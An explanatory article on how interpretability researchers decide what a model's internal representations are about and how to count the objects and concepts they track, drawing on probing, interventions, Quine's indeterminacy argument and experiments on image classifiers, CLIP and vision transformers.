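# How researchers work out which objects and concepts a trained model's internal representations are about, and how they count them

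## What it means to say that a model represents something

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, in terms that people can understand. Much of the work consists of claims about what patterns of numbers inside a model represent, or are about. For example, a researcher might report that a pattern in an image classifier represents dogs, or that a pattern in a language model represents a square on a game board, a person in a story, or fear. Together, many such claims amount to an ontology for the model, which is a list of the kinds of things its internal states distinguish, such as objects, properties, relations or events.

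Every entry on such a list raises a question about evidence. What makes it true that the pattern is about dogs, when the model has only ever received pixels or text? Each entry also raises a question about counting. If a text mentions several dogs, the model may have one general representation of dogs, a separate one for each animal, or a new one each time the word appears. Philosophers worked on both questions long before language models existed, and interpretability researchers have borrowed from them. The borrowed tools make little sense without some explanation of how the models work, so that comes first.

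### Activations, positions and directions

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. This list is a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Because the weights stay the same after training while the activations change with the input, researchers look in the activations for information about a particular input.

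A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for every token at every layer. Ten tokens and thirty layers give three hundred vectors. A claim about what the model represents therefore applies to a particular layer and token position. Layers can also bring in information from other positions, so the vector for the word "dog" may contain a lot of information about the rest of the sentence. In GPT-type models, which process text from left to right, it cannot contain information about later words.

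Sometimes a single entry in the vector, a unit, tracks something recognisable. More often researchers look for a direction, a fixed vector *v* in the same space, and measure how far an activation *h* extends along it:

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

With v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 5), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. The large third entry of *h* makes no difference because the third entry of *v* is 0. Researchers interpret the result as the strength of a feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report a common hypothesis that models spread their features over many units, along directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

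Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, reduces the set-up to a form that fits most experiments. Cut the model in two at a chosen layer and position. The upstream part turns an input *s* into an activation vector h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into an output. A task *D* is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are, and the pattern of activations for the task is the whole collection

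h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D}.

Her question is when h(D) represents a property *Z* of the inputs, for instance whether a word is a noun or a verb.

### Vehicle and content

A representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or computational item that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. In the printed word "cat", the vehicle is a shape in ink and the content is a kind of animal. In a model, the vehicle might be a unit, a direction or a region of activation space. Vehicles cause other vehicles and eventually an output, and we make sense of that chain of causes by referring to the vehicles' contents.

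As Williams and colleagues point out, "feature" can mean a direction inside the model or a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Researchers often use the word in both senses, so someone who writes that a model has a thousand dog features may have found a thousand directions, or may believe that the model distinguishes a thousand things about dogs. These two claims need separate evidence.

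The number of vehicles need not match the number of things they represent. Harding takes the whole pattern h(D) as the primary vehicle, because a single vector is informative only relative to some way of decoding the others. Similarly, a sailor can learn something from a flag on a mast only because other flags could have flown there. One pattern can also represent several things, since the same vectors may carry information about whether a noun is singular and about the grammar of the whole sentence.

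The word "feature" also obscures differences between kinds of content. In "Anna's dog barked", Anna is an object (philosophers count people as objects), barking is a property of the dog, ownership is a relation between the two, and *that Anna's dog barked* is a proposition, something true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses features that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge looks like a concept of an object. One for unsafe code may stand for a whole proposition, that this code is unsafe. A feature labeled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters, but a system can flatter without having a concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a trait of the model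 without representing anything.

The same concepts can be active in a model when it represents different propositions. In Chalmers's example, *kill* and *humans* can be active for both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Even if researchers identify the complete proposition, they still have to work out whether the model treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

### Information, use and error

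In machine learning people often call any intermediate activation a representation. The claims at issue here need more than that, and Harding collects three criteria that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept in some version:

- Information: the pattern of activations bears information about the property *Z*.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get *Z* wrong for some input.

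She offers them as building blocks for a theory and stops short of calling them necessary and sufficient conditions.

Many things carry information about something else. Smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes. If carrying information were enough for representation, a person's heart rate would represent excitement, and causes would represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. Correlation also fails to settle which of several things is represented. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects in the world and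 with a small piece of texture, so correlation alone gives no reason to say that the cells represent one of these rather than another.

Defining representation as carrying information also leaves no room for mistakes. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that a face area in the brain responds to such outlets just as it does to faces. Its activity then carries information about the condition "face or face-like outlet", and by that standard it is never wrong. The response to an outlet counts as an error only if we consider what the activity is for, such as finding other people.

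Chalmers notes that theories that base a representation's content on how it is used handle abstract concepts, such as addition or democracy, better than theories based on correlation, because no simple signal in the environment correlates with these concepts. However, use-based theories often leave the content indeterminate. In one study he reviews, Meng and colleagues located activations in the language model GPT-J that matter for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited the model so that it answered "Rome" instead. The edited model's output also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The method therefore seems sensitive to particular words rather than to concepts. The activations did affect the output, but it remained unclear whether they represented the tower or only a learned association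 between words.

Theories of content increasingly appeal both to what a state varies with and to how it affects what the model does. On such a view, a state is about dogs if it varies with dogs over the relevant range of inputs and leads the model to respond in a way that suits an input about dogs. Williams and colleagues mention a rival family of theories, on which a model's internal states represent things because the relations among the states mirror the relations among those things, as in a map.

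Researchers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs on the list. Harding includes it because representation should help to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to her first two but rejects this one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, so a diagnostic list can do without them. Chalmers treats the possibility of error more as a requirement for any good theory of content than as something that helps to determine the content in a given case. The criterion is useful to experimenters whichever of them is right. If an internal state indicates "verb" when the word is a noun, and the model then makes exactly the error expected from mistaking the noun for a verb, the link between the state and the behaviour is unlikely to be a chance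 correlation.

### What a probe can show

The usual instrument for the information test is the probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations while they leave the model itself alone. Someone who wants to know whether layer 5 carries information about parts of speech runs many sentences through the model, stores the layer-5 vector for each word, pairs each vector with the correct label, and trains the probe to predict the label from the vector. The test is how well it predicts labels for vectors that it has not seen. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, describes this training as an estimate of mutual information between activations and property, and the link is exact enough to write down. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the label that knowledge of the activation removes:

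I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, can never fall below H(Z | h). Harding concludes that a good probe guarantees that the activations hold a minimum amount of information about the label. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.8 bits of information about the distinction. A bad probe does not show that the activations hold little information, since the information may be in a form that this probe cannot read.

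Most researchers prefer linear probes, which do little more than measure activations along one or a few directions, because a later layer could plausibly pick up information in that form. Baker and colleagues observe that the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the objects in view, but that extracting it takes a good deal of further processing. A sufficiently powerful probe could do that processing itself, and its success would then reflect the probe more than the retina.

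The same can happen with text. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe for parts of speech may simply learn that "walk" goes with "verb", without using any information in the model about the word's role in its sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task to check for this. It 
assigns each word type, or vocabulary entry, one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and every occurrence of the word keeps that tag whatever its context. No rule of grammar connects "dog" with its random tag, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

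They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The figures below are percentages for its first layer. A multi-layer probe here has one intermediate layer of its own.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multi-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multi-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the large multi-layer probe learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. A linear probe scored slightly higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was greater on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to tell which word is present, and that probes exploit this.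 This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to attribute an ontology to the model, because a state that identifies the word "dog" is easy to mistake for one that represents nouns.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects to the design of control tasks. A control task gives a word the same label everywhere, whereas in real English a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best possible solution is therefore to memorise the label of each word and guess the most frequent label for unseen words, so the task hardly resembles natural language. The objection is fair, and a low selectivity score shows only that the probe was able to memorise, which does not prove that it did. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety,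 presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy.

Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would succeed when the experimenters transplanted them. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, so they had picked up more than position.

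These controls can't show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. The probe is an extra network that the researcher has attached, and the model's own later layers may not compute what it computes. Information can be present in a layer because it was in the input and no earlier step removed it, or because it correlates with something else the model needs. Baker and colleagues give the example of image classifiers trained only to name an object's category. A linear decoder can recover the object's pose from their middle layers, even though the category doesn't depend on pose. Decoding cannot settle whether the classifiers use pose to determine the category. This limit is one of principle, and it would hold even if most decodable properties turned out to matter.

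### Interventions

To test use, researchers change an activation in the middle of a computation and let the model carry on from there. With a direction *v* of length one, they can add a multiple of it, h + αv, which raises the strength of the feature by α. They can also take it out:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

In the earlier example, removing the component along *v* turns (2, 1, 5) into (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose extent along *v* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third entry does not change. If the direction represents dogs and the model uses it that way, the first change should push the output towards dogs, and the second should make the model worse at tasks involving dogs.

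According to Harding, a clean experiment requires an intervention that reduces certainty about the property *Z* in every probe that is a plausible stand-in for the way the downstream layers read *Z*. The predictions of probes for all other properties must stay roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information about *Z*. For example, suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, the probabilities should shift to 50 per cent each. A shift to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" might also count as worse performance, but it would not be evidence that the model had represented number, because the most likely verb is still singular.

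The same method can test for error if the change is made in the opposite direction. In a hypothetical example from Harding, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone proposes that this is because it wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. The experimenter changes the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, and leaves everything else unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, that supports the explanation. Experimenters have made a similar change in Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello, by altering its representation of what a square contains.

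Real experiments only approximate this, because nobody can train probes for every property and one change can damage several things at once. A researcher might remove the information about whether nouns are singular, see the model choose the wrong verb forms, and conclude that it had used that information to choose them, when the intervention had also scrambled its analysis of the sentence. Harding treats her conditions as an ideal that experiments meet to varying degrees, and the better an experiment meets them, the stronger the claim it supports. This approach seems right. A probe alone supports the claim that the model carries information about a property. An intervention with few side effects can also support the claim that the model uses that information, and sometimes that it can misrepresent the property.

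### Quine's rabbits

All of this assumes that someone has already proposed a content to test. The American philosopher W. V. Quine considered how far evidence can narrow down such proposals. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who assent to the one-word sentence "Gavagai" in the situations in which an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit". The two match as whole sentences, but this does not establish that *gavagai* is a word for rabbits.

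But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage, a brief slice of a rabbit's life, and there are undetached rabbit parts, such as an attached ear. If *gavagai* applied to stages or to parts, the speakers would assent on exactly the same occasions. Quine adds two stranger candidates, the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, and rabbithood, a universal present wherever there is a rabbit. Pointing doesn't settle which one the word applies to, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it, a part of it and the other candidates.

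A question about sameness or number would help, such as "Is this the same gavagai as that?" or "Do we have here one gavagai or two?" If the linguist points to an ear and then to a foot, there is one rabbit but two rabbit parts. If he points now and again in a minute, there is one rabbit but two rabbit stages. But he must first know which native expressions mean "same", "one" and "two", and he has only the same sort of evidence to work from. A translator who wants "gavagai" to mean a rabbit stage can always adjust the translation of those expressions to fit. The encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman (1908–2000)* gives an example in which one translation has "Is this the same rabbit as that?" and the other has "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" Both fit every yes and no that the speakers give. Quine grants that one can find out what an animal or a speaker treats as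 *similar*, but his point concerns numerical identity, whether this is the very same thing as that.

The argument largely applies to probes too. Suppose a probe finds a state that is active for pictures of dogs. Every picture labeled "dog" could equally be labeled "dog stage" or "undetached dog part". Mutual information depends only on how the labels divide up the inputs, so renaming the labels leaves I(Z; h) unchanged. An intervention that makes the model produce more text about dogs also makes it produce more text about dog stages. Such experiments establish only similarity in Quine's sense, meaning that the model groups these inputs together.

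Still, someone interpreting a model has more evidence than Quine's linguist. Quine's argument concerns behaviour; in the words of *Dissonant Notes on the Theory of Reference*, "there is no behavioral evidence" that would favour rabbits over the alternatives. Chalmers contrasts Quine and Donald Davidson with David Lewis, who in 1974 allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about a person. For a neural network, the corresponding facts are its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and researchers can have nearly all of them. This evidence can help distinguish interpretations that fit the same behaviour but suggest different mechanisms. If the model's states stood for momentary dog stages, one would expect an extra step that joins stages into a series before the model can answer how many dogs there are. If they stood for lasting dogs, one might find a single state that the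 model uses and updates whenever the text returns to the same animal. Researchers can look for the joining step and try to disable it.

When two contents fit the same states, there is also reason to prefer the one that makes the causal explanation simpler and predicts what happens in new cases. If no computation in the model ever separates attached parts from detached ones, "undetached" adds nothing to "undetached dog part". Harding applies a similar rule to probes, keeping only the smaller of two equally successful probes of the same kind, and this rule could reasonably be extended to contents.

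This approach helps a great deal against the rival interpretations that trouble interpretability researchers in practice. A state that seems to represent "dog" might instead represent the word "dog", the topic of pets, or perhaps furry textures, and researchers can distinguish these by testing the model on "hound", on a text about cats, or on a rug. The approach helps only partly against Quine's own alternatives. Someone willing to redescribe the machinery can still say that a state which links two mentions as *the same dog* really links them as *stages of one dog series*, since the activations are the same under either description. Choosing between the descriptions then depends on a preference for the simpler account, which researchers can defend by its results but cannot derive from the network.

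Asking a model trained on English how many dogs there are can show how to interpret the words in its output, but not whether its internal states divide the world in the same way as those words do. Quine allows that within English, where the words "all", "are" and "same" are settled, a speaker's assent to "All Fs are Gs and vice versa" can distinguish "bachelor" from "part of a bachelor". Philosophers have also questioned whether the deviant translations work as smoothly as Quine supposed. *Gavagai again* (Robert Williams, 2007) lists attempted counterexamples by Evans and Fodor and later attempts to patch the argument. If some of those counterexamples hold, there are fewer rival translations than Quine thought, and the interpreter is in a better position.

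### One concept, two dogs, three words

Quine's linguist could not yet ask questions about sameness and number, but an experimenter can build them into a text, such as "Anna has a dog and Ben has a dog; Anna's dog barked."

There is one concept here, *dog*, a general representation that applies to many things. It has two instances, Anna's dog and Ben's. The word "dog" occurs three times, which makes three text tokens if the model treats the word as one unit. In Hewitt and Liang's terms, there is one word type with three word tokens. Philosophers also use "token" for an instance of a concept, so they could call each dog a token of its kind, but here it refers only to text. The three mentions, "a dog", "a dog" and "Anna's dog", have only two referents, because the first and third refer to the same animal.

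Suppose a researcher finds a direction that is strongly active at all three positions of "dog". This is a common result, and by itself it supports the count of one. But the direction might represent the word rather than the concept, and testing it on a version with "hound" or a French translation would help to decide which. The result doesn't show how many animals there are, because the direction would look the same whether the three mentions referred to one dog or three.

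To show that a model represents two separate dogs, an experimenter would have to find a pattern in the activations that is alike at the first and third mentions, which refer to Anna's dog, and different at the second, which refers to Ben's. The experimenter would also have to show that the model uses this pattern. Suppose the text adds that Anna's dog is a poodle and Ben's is a terrier, and the model is asked which breed barked. Changing the pattern at the third mention to match the second instead of the first should then change the answer from poodle to terrier. The experimenter would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that the first and third mentions are alike only because the name "Anna" is close to both. A text in which Anna owns both dogs, and only the older one barks, removes that clue.

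A model's information about a particular dog, such as Anna's, may be spread over several positions in the text. In a left-to-right model, the vector at the first "dog" cannot include the barking, which comes at the end of the sentence, but the vector at "barked" can draw on everything before it. A researcher who counts active positions will therefore be counting places in the text rather than dogs. A model could also have a clear *dog* direction at all three positions and still do no better than chance when asked whose dog barked.

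## Image models: from units that detect a concept to patches that belong to one object

A concept is easier to locate in a picture than in a text. A person can outline the dog in a photograph, and researchers can lay that outline over a map of a network's activations. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this into a procedure for naming units in convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier at the time. Each unit in such a network repeats the same small calculation at every location in the picture, so its activations form a coarse map of where it responds.

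### Naming a unit

The procedure needs a large set of pictures in which people have outlined and labeled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, the researchers keep only the locations with the strongest activations, which turns the map into a region. They compare this region with the labeled ones by a score called intersection over union:

IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

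Here A is the region where the unit is strongly active, C is the region labeled with the concept, and the bars stand for size. Suppose a single picture has 100 cells, 20 of which show a dog, and the unit is strongly active in 10 cells, 6 of them on the dog. The two regions together cover 10 + 20 − 6 = 24 cells, so the score is 6/24 = 0.25. A perfect match would score 1. The unit gets the name of the best-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

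A unit's score drops if it misses part of the object or is active outside it. A unit active in 5 cells, all on the dog's head, also scores 0.25 (5/20) for "dog". If the label set includes heads, that unit will probably get a different label.

Some units matched things that nobody had taught the network to classify. For example, a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars had units for "airplane" (discussed in Räz, 2023, *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*). Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in a layer do. They rotated the layer's axes, which preserves its information but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. The mixtures matched the labelled concepts less well. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the same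 method, concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of arbitrary axes.

### What a match is worth

That result is about units as a group and doesn't show how well any one unit matches its name. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues show ten units from one layer of a ResNet, a widely used classifier, with scores between 0.087 and 0.293. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds such scores unimpressive and the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low. In the dog example, a unit active in 6 cells, only one of them on the dog, would score 1/25, or 0.04, which is exactly the threshold.

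The low scores are partly an effect of the method. A region that keeps only the strongest activations may be much smaller than the object, and a region of 10 cells can score at most 0.5 against a dog that covers 20. But the method less easily explains Freiesleben's other figures. Even in the ResNet, the most interpretable of the networks, only a small fraction of the units passed the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the labeled concepts matched any unit. Up to 37 units matched "airplane", so counting named units would overstate the number of distinct concepts in the model's ontology.

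A single unit can also respond to several concepts, in which case it is called polysemantic. When researchers generated pictures to activate one unit as strongly as possible, the results contained cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Räz mentions the possible explanation that a network with limited space packs several concepts into one unit. A procedure that gives each unit only its best-scoring name will hide the unit's other concepts.

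Freiesleben says that part of a model represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and removing it takes away the concept's role in the model's predictions. These conditions are close to the criteria of information and use. Network Dissection tests only the first. In a 2018 follow-up study that Freiesleben reviews, Zhou and colleagues removed units and found little effect on overall performance. Accuracy on individual classes fell by around 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make the ResNet only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. This doesn't follow if the units can stand in for one another, because removing all 37 would then do much more harm than removing one. The small effects do count against the claim that any single unit is *the* representation of airplanes.

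Leavitt and Morcos, whose experiments Freiesleben also describes, found further evidence that classifiers don't need units of this kind. They added a term to the training objective to make units more or less selective for particular classes. Discouraging selectivity sometimes improved performance, and enforcing it made performance worse.

Freiesleben counts Räz among those who find the evidence for concepts in single units compelling, but Räz is more cautious. He thinks the methods show that networks learn relations among concepts, for example that fur and paws are useful for recognising both cats and dogs. He says that concepts are also spread over many units and even several layers.

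His main worry is that Network Dissection can only find concepts in its label set, so the best match may still be wrong because the right answer may not be in the set. This is Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument. Letting people look at the regions and name them freely would allow more labels, but a region that shows a plane also shows a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the unit may be responding to that. This is Quine's problem again, though here it would help to show the network a tube that isn't a plane.

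Researchers can also avoid a fixed label set by deriving categories from the activations themselves. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, did this for V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict hidden parts of videos. An algorithm sorted the model's activation vectors into at most eight numbered clusters, and Liu checked whether the cluster assignments differed between pairs of actions chosen to contrast in, say, grasp angle. They differed only slightly. The assignments carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the action, whereas telling two equally common actions apart every time would take one bit. Someone also still has to work out what each cluster represents.

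### Concepts as directions

A concept that is spread over many units may still correspond to one direction in a layer's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) describes how to find this direction for a concept the researcher chooses. For red, the researcher runs pictures of red things and a set of random pictures through the classifier and stores the layer's activations. A logistic regression then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the red side.

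So far this is a linear probe. The method goes further by asking whether the direction affects the output. Let F_k(h) be the score that the later layers give to class *k* when the layer's activation is *h*, and let ε be a small number. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is then roughly

[F_k(h + εv) − F_k(h)] / ε.

If this is positive across many pictures of fire engines, adding a little red makes the classifier more likely to answer "fire engine". Räz describes the test as measuring how well the concept's vector lines up with the class's vector. For small steps this is nearly equivalent, because the change in the score depends on the angle between *v* and the direction in which the score rises fastest.

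The method showed that colour mattered for classifying fire engines, and that one network relied on gender to classify aprons, which it associated with women. Directions for colours and shapes separated examples well in early layers, while directions for more complex concepts, such as gender, did so in later layers. None of these concepts had to be specified when the network was trained.

However, the researcher defines the concept by examples, and examples always have more than one thing in common. Freiesleben imagines a set in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. The resulting vector may stand for *orange* rather than *basketball*, and the sensitivity test can't reveal this, because a step along *v* adds both together. A clean intervention in Harding's sense would have to separate the two. Adding brown basketballs and oranges to the pictures would help. Räz accepts that the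 number and variety of examples have no limit in principle, though they have obvious limits in practice.

A larger gap is that the method can only test concepts that people can supply examples of. Classifiers also rely on patterns that people do not use, such as fine textures typical of sweaters, and a list of concepts compiled this way will omit such patterns. They help explain why adding a little invisible noise to a picture of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon.

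In the preprint *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Räz (2022) suggests applying several imperfect methods to the same network and trusting a concept more if they find it independently. This is sensible as long as the methods are independent, because two methods that use the same pictures of orange basketballs would make the same mistake.

### A family tree of concepts

An ontology usually includes both kinds of things and the relations between them. For example, cats and dogs are animals, and cars and trucks are vehicles. In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) tried to extract such a hierarchy from CLIP, a model that learned to place pictures and their captions close together in one activation space. They started from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures that includes cats, frogs, ships and trucks.

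The researchers gave CLIP a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class and stored the resulting vectors. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the two closest vectors or groups until one group was left, producing a tree. Each group's vector is the average of its members. If "cat" were at (4, 1) and "dog" at (2, 3), their parent would be at (3, 2). To name the parent, the researchers looked up its members in ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between concepts, and collected everything connected to them by relations such as *is a*, *part of*, *has property* or *made of*. They then chose the name whose CLIP vector was closest to the parent's.

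They tested each tree by using it to classify new pictures, starting at the root and moving at each branch to the nearest child. With the largest version of CLIP, the tree classified 92 per cent of the pictures correctly, against 95 per cent when they compared each picture directly with the ten class names. A smaller version reached only 46 per cent, against 70 for the direct comparison, and its tree first checked for "vehicle" and then for "meat". These results used bare class names as input. When the researchers put "a photo of a" before each name, the accuracy of the smaller model's tree rose to 67 per cent. The weights had not changed, so much of the improvement came from the phrasing.

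The distances between the vectors are facts about CLIP, given those phrases, such as whether "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck". The hierarchy also depends on the method. The researchers chose the ten classes, and this kind of clustering produces a tree from any set of points, whether or not they have a natural hierarchy. The researchers also tried several ways of measuring distance and merging groups, and preferred the ones whose trees agreed best with human labels, without cross-validating the choice. The names of the inner branches came from ConceptNet, and the candidates included what things are made of, so a name like "meat" can easily appear.

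Even a plausible label for a branch can be misleading. Keser and colleagues point out that a model might group cats with dogs because both are mammals or because people photograph both indoors, and the unlabeled tree would look the same in either case. The experiment also doesn't show that CLIP uses "animal" as a step toward "cat", because the researchers' procedure moved down the tree. The hierarchy is best read as a summary of the similarities among ten chosen phrases in CLIP, with labels that people added.

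They also tried the reverse, writing an existing hierarchy into the phrases (as in "animal, pet, cat") and checking whether CLIP still classified pictures correctly. With parents taken from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, the largest model's accuracy fell from 95 to 52 per cent. The errors were mostly in classes whose parents had technical names such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", and Keser and colleagues conclude that CLIP's knowledge is inconsistent with those parts of the hierarchy or lacks them. The prefix "a photo of a" had mattered a lot, so part of the drop may be due to the phrases looking nothing like captions.

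### Do these two patches belong to the same object?

None of these methods counts individual objects. If a picture shows two cats, a "cat" unit or direction will be active on both, because they are two objects but one concept. To tell the cats apart, researchers need something that the patches of one cat share and the patches of the other lack.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether vision transformers represent which parts of a picture belong to the same object. These models process pictures much as language models process text. They divide a picture into small square patches (37 × 37 = 1,369 in this study) and compute an activation vector for each patch at every layer. The researchers trained probes to predict from the vectors *x* and *y* of two patches whether both lie on the same object. The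 correct answers came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which each object has its own outline.

The form of the probe matters here. A linear probe can only add up a contribution from *x* and a contribution from *y*. Suppose one number in each vector is +1 on the left cat and −1 on the right cat. For two patches of the same cat the sum is +2 or −2, and for patches of different cats it is 0, so no single cut-off separates "same" from "different". The product does separate them: it is +1 whenever the patches belong together and −1 otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe,

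P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

which projects each vector into a smaller space, multiplies the results together and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. From the middle layers onwards it did better than the linear probe. It also did better than a probe that first assigned each patch to a class, such as *car*, and then compared the classes.

The researchers compared models trained in four ways. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" gives a baseline accuracy of 72.6 per cent.

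| Model | What it was trained to do | Accuracy (%) | Points above 72.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching outputs for altered views of one picture | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| Supervised ViT-L | Predict a picture's class label | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match pictures with captions | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | Reconstruct hidden patches | 76.3 | 3.7 |

All four models are large vision transformers, so the difference between them suggests that the information comes from particular kinds of training and not only from the architecture. Applying one threshold to the distance between two patches' embeddings scores 77.2 per cent, a better baseline than 72.6 per cent for judging how much the probe adds.

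To find out whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues disrupted it at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They shuffled the part of each vector that the probe reads among the patches of the picture, so that a patch of the cat might receive the part from a patch of the sofa. Then they retrained simple classifiers on the result to outline things in the picture. The average overlap score (intersection over union) fell from 44.1 to 39.2 per cent for outlining classes, and from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent for outlining individual objects. The model's training loss also rose, from 0.618 to 0.675.

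We would expect the larger loss on individual objects if the shuffled part encodes which patches belong together. But any disturbance of this size might lower the score somewhat, and shuffling a different, equally large part of the vectors would show by how much. In a further test, Li and colleagues replaced each patch's part with the average for its true object, and the score for individual objects rose to 37.0. This is weaker evidence, because they computed the averages from the correct outlines, which gave the model part of the answer. They say that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks. They also found that the model's attention, through which one patch takes in information from another, correlated with the probe's scores in the middle layers, but only modestly (0.16 and 0.20).

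### Two objects of one kind

The probe's high overall accuracy doesn't show that it can tell two cats apart, because most pairs of different objects in a photograph are also of different kinds, and a probe could do well by telling cats from sofas. Li and colleagues made a test picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another brand and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe mostly grouped patches by the car they belonged to. In later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. In a simpler picture with two identical cars, many pairs of patches from different cars scored close to 1 by the final layer, meaning the probe treated them as parts of the same object. This suggests that the model separates individual objects for part of the computation and then merges them by class. Pictures made for the test are limited evidence, but the probe also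 separated overlapping deer in a photograph and linked the divided regions of a single deer.

Li and colleagues prove that the model needs information about position to distinguish two identical cars. If two patches look the same and the model receives no information about where they are, attention and every other step compute the same result for both. They also found that a patch's coordinates become harder to read from the activations at layer 21, late in the network, which is consistent with the merging of the cars.

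This complicates another of their results. In a picture of four identical cars, they took corresponding patches, such as the same spot on each car's left headlight, and subtracted one car's activation from another's. The differences formed a separate cluster for each pair of cars, which they interpret as a sign of object identity. But corresponding patches on two cars are always the same distance apart in the picture, so a model that represented only location could also produce these clusters.

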